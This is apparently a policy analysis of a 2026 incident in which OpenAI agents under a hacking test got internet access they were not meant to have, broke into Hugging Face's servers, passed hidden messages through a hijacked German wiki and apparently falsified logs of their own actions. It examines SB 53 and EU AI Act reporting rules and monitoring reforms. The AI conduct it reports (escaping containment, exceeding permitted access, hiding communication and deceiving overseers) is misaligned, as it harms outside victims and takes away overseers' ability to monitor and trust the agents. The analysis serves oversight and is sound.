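On 21 July 2026, twelve days before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a test of their hacking ability, with some safeguards switched off. The agents were not supposed to have internet access, but they found a way to get it and looked for help in passing the test. According to OpenAI (2026), they ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a more capable research model that the company never intended to release. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) acknowledges that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data.

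On 30 July Anthropic said that some of its Claude models had hacked into three companies during cybersecurity tests (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). Constantin reports that Meta also disclosed a breakout within days of OpenAI's announcement.

### Who learned what, and when

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents at OpenAI exchange messages and reach the internet without permission | One internal team |
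| 5–7 July | OpenAI investigates an overloaded system, pauses some tests and restarts them | Security staff, whose leaders do not know about the agents' messages |
| 11–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an attack by an unknown AI agent | The public and law enforcement |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI gets a security alert and traces the attack to its own agents | OpenAI, then Hugging Face and the European Commission |
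| 21 July | OpenAI announces its involvement | The public |
| 30 July | Anthropic announces its three break-ins | The public; the Commission already knew |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its report, including what the team saw in May | The public |

OpenAI said in July that its security team had discovered the activity internally. But Security Affairs' *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face for Days Before Being Detected* quotes a Reuters report that OpenAI realised its agent was responsible only after Hugging Face's announcement. Both accounts can be true, since OpenAI's timeline puts the alert three days after that announcement.

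Hugging Face did not know who had attacked it, but it had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement when OpenAI spoke up, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. An investigation might have led to OpenAI anyway, so OpenAI may deserve less credit for coming forward.

### Applying SB 53's four definitions

California requires developers to report four kinds of critical safety incident. The first in the table concerns a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

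| SB 53's definition | The Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury | No reported injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | Far below 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage |
| Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control of its agents, but there was no reported injury |
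| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Disputed |

Only the fourth definition could apply. Soon after the disclosure, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined its elements in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* and found each one uncertain.

They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, but at the time nobody outside the company knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The case for deception became stronger in August, when Wijk and colleagues found that agents had researched how to falsify the records of their own actions and had done so on a small scale in roughly 7% of the assessed transcripts.

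The next element is probably met as well, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking ability, not to see whether agents would deceive it or attack a real company.

Arnold and Llerena considered the last element, increased catastrophic risk, the hardest to satisfy. The attack caused limited financial harm and fell far short of the mass injury or damage that SB 53 describes. But the law's list of ways a catastrophe could happen includes both an unsupervised cyberattack and a model that evades its developer's control, and OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot" about loss of control. A regulator could reasonably argue that the incident demonstrated a greater risk even though it did little damage.

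California disagreed, saying the attack fell short of the reporting threshold, as Pho reported. The wording of the law makes this understandable, because three definitions require harm that did not occur and the fourth requires all of its elements to be met. But to apply the fourth definition properly, the state needs to know what the agents did and how dangerous it was, and a report is supposed to provide that information. Arnold and Llerena make this criticism, and the transcripts support it, since the evidence of falsified records came out five weeks after OpenAI's first announcement.

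New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same words, so their laws would probably not have required a report either. In November, after the facts had become public, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the attack despite the lack of a reporting duty.

### Whether the EU AI Act applied

The AI Act's definition of a serious incident lists the same harms as the Code's reporting deadlines, such as death or serious damage to property, except cybersecurity breaches. A break-in that exposes some private data therefore does not clearly fit that definition. But OpenAI has signed the Code, which lists serious cybersecurity breaches, so it would have had trouble arguing that an attack on dozens of another company's servers was too minor to report.

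OpenAI's better argument is that the act did not apply at all. The act exempts research, testing and development of models that are not yet on the market. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, cites this exemption and adds that the act's article on incident reports relates to market access. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* similarly notes that the duties begin when a company places a model on the market, and that OpenAI never released the model that led the attack.

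One of two replies is that the exemption does not cover testing in the real world. According to MLex (2026), it is unclear how this limit applies when a model escapes from a test that was supposed to be contained. The phrase seems to describe tests that a company plans to run outside the laboratory, and OpenAI planned no such test. But this test did hurt people outside, and contained tests deserve an exemption largely because they cannot do that.

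The other reply is that GPT-5.6 Sol was a released product, available in Europe, as DIGITAL SME points out. This reply is simpler and stronger because it doesn't depend on how a court reads the exemption for unreleased models. Sol played a smaller part in the attack, but OpenAI reports that agents running on it reproduced one of the exploits and copied private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset.

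Herbosch (2026) concludes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. For example, if OpenAI had run the same test with only the research model, the argument about Sol would not have applied, even though the damage to Hugging Face could have been the same or worse. A company's most capable models are often unreleased, so the exemption could exclude the incidents that regulators most need to hear about.

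### What OpenAI reported to the AI Office

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told them about their incidents before announcing them publicly. OpenAI therefore informed Brussels within about a day of tracing the attack to its agents, well inside the Code's five-day limit for cybersecurity breaches.

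OpenAI's record on two smaller incidents is less clear. In the spring, its agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and wrote roughly 18,000 posts there in two months to pass messages to one another. Independent security researchers said its agents also targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the rest.

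| Incident | Who made it public first | Formal report to the AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Yes |
| German wiki | Outside researchers | Probably, but at an unknown date |
| RubyGems | Outside researchers | None by 18 September |

News outlets disagree about whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident to the European Commission. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* quotes a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, who confirmed in September that a report had arrived. Fortune (2026) also reports the confirmation. Euractiv wrote in passing on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported the incident. A named official's confirmation is better evidence, so OpenAI probably did file a report. Regnier would not say when. The timing matters because the act requires companies to report "without undue delay", and OpenAI's leaders had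 known about the wiki for weeks before they acknowledged it publicly on 5 September.

Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may interpret the duty to report narrowly. That would be a bad sign if the agents did attack RubyGems, but if OpenAI's account is right, it may have had nothing to report. Either way, under the AI Act it was up to OpenAI to notice the problem and decide how serious it was.

### The AI Office's questions and the American subpoenas

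The AI Office sent its first formal requests, titled "Simple request for information", on 24 August. Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55, which include assessing risks, securing their models and reporting serious incidents. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The security questions included whether models ran in environments they could not break out of.

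Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic as part of an investigation into the hacks. According to Constantin's summary of Euronews' report in *AI must remain under human direction* (2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient. If so, the office had learned enough from those documents to know that something was missing. But Virkkunen did not name the companies and said the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world, so a request is not by itself a sign that the AI Office distrusted the developer that received it.

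In November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more pointed questions, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

Two members of the US Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, had already sent OpenAI a similar question after the Hugging Face attack, asking whether it knew of other cases. Ryan said the company had refused to answer, Fortune reported. OpenAI risks little by declining to answer two congressmen, but a misleading answer to a formal EU request can lead to a fine. The public will not see most of the answers to the EU, however, because the AI Office will keep them confidential.

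The AI Office may also want to interview AI companies' employees. Fortune (2026) reports that the Commission reserves the right to do so during investigations, although the act's articles on information requests and model evaluations do not expressly give it that power. An interview with someone from the team that noticed the agents in May would probably reveal more about culture than another set of documents.

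American authorities used older powers that do not depend on SB 53's definitions. In late August Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In October the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, CBS News reported. The agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. It can act against deceptive business practices, so it has a reason to compare the companies' internal records with what they told customers about safety. As with the EU's requests, the public will see little of this material unless a case follows.

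### Proposals to widen SB 53

Constantin reports that OpenAI asked for SB 53 to be strengthened for models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for serious incidents, which OpenAI defined as behaviour that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development.

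The definition would cover the attack on Hugging Face. The word "could" improves on the current law because it removes the need to wait for harm. But the definition would probably not cover the events of late May, because the agents were then mostly misusing OpenAI's own systems, or the wiki incident, where there may have been no confidential information to compromise. Outsiders would also learn nothing from monitoring unless developers had to report what they found.

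Arnold and Llerena would go further and require companies to report unexpected events that show advanced abilities in areas such as biology and hacking, or failures of safety and security, even if nobody has been harmed. Under that rule, the May events and the wiki would probably both count. To keep the burden reasonable, the law could let companies send a short notice first and a full report later, and anonymise and combine their reports. Arnold and Llerena would also give officials investigative powers and let them refine the rules over time.

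A broader duty would bring in many more reports, some trivial, and a small state office could struggle to find the important ones. But the proposal is more useful than OpenAI's for studying safety culture, because it would capture near misses.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, proposes a different remedy, a law that would make companies publish records of what their engineers asked agents to do and what the agents did. The engineers' requests would be particularly useful because they would show what staff had allowed, but attackers could also learn the agents' methods from complete records.

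### Quick disclosure and earlier warnings

OpenAI announced its involvement a day after tracing the attack, having told the Commission first, and published a long report five weeks later. It had no clear legal duty to do most of this. These are good signs of safety culture, but not strong ones, because the victim had already gone public.

Suppose that in this situation 90% of companies with a strong safety culture and 70% of those with a weak one would confess within a day. A prompt confession would then lower the estimated chance of a weak culture only from 30% to 25%. If nobody outside had known of an attack, the shares might be 60% and 15%, and the same confession would lower the estimate to 10%. These figures are invented, but the wiki incident suggests that the difference is real. OpenAI's leaders stayed silent about it for weeks, and outside researchers told the public first. That incident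 was also much less serious, which may explain some of the delay.

The pauses are better evidence because they delayed OpenAI's work. OpenAI stopped development and testing of its advanced models for two weeks in August, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* (2026), an AI-generated summary of press coverage. OpenAI's own account describes a narrower pause, in one stage of training, reinforcement learning, for its latest models intended for release. The company moved staff to safety and security work, and its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold on 26 August. A company that gave safety little weight would have been reluctant to accept such delays, although it might have accepted them while prosecutors and politicians were watching.

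OpenAI also rewrote its internal rules. It now requires software to monitor its more capable models' written reasoning during all training and testing that involves tool use. After an alert of the highest severity, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The new rules also clarify who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. In September OpenAI promised a framework for disclosing such incidents within weeks and announced one eleven days later, when it also disclosed further cases of misbehaviour.

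The events before July show more about how OpenAI worked when nobody outside was watching. CyberScoop's *Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* dates the start of the problem to more than two months before the break-in. An internal team saw some of it in late May, but the leaders who handled the July investigation did not understand its significance and let testing resume. OpenAI concedes that it responded poorly to early warnings and that some should have led it to act sooner.

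OpenAI also had monitoring software that it already used on many training runs, but not on these tests. It estimates that the current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Outsiders don't know whether nobody thought of using the software on these tests or someone decided against it to save time or computing power, which would be a much worse sign.

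The public also depends on OpenAI's account of what happened in May, because OpenAI limited the outside reviewers to the period from 26 June to 13 July. The reviewers did not check the claims in OpenAI's report. Wijk and colleagues also disclose that, while drafting and redacting, they considered the risk that a harsh review would discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, though they stand by their conclusions.

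OpenAI deserves some credit for admitting to the warnings, because neither SB 53 nor the public part of the EU's rules would have made them public. The admission also makes OpenAI hard to compare with its rivals. Anthropic's and Meta's models broke out of tests too, so the failure to contain agents does little to distinguish OpenAI. Outsiders can't tell whether the missed warnings do, because they don't know whether staff at the other two companies also saw warnings.
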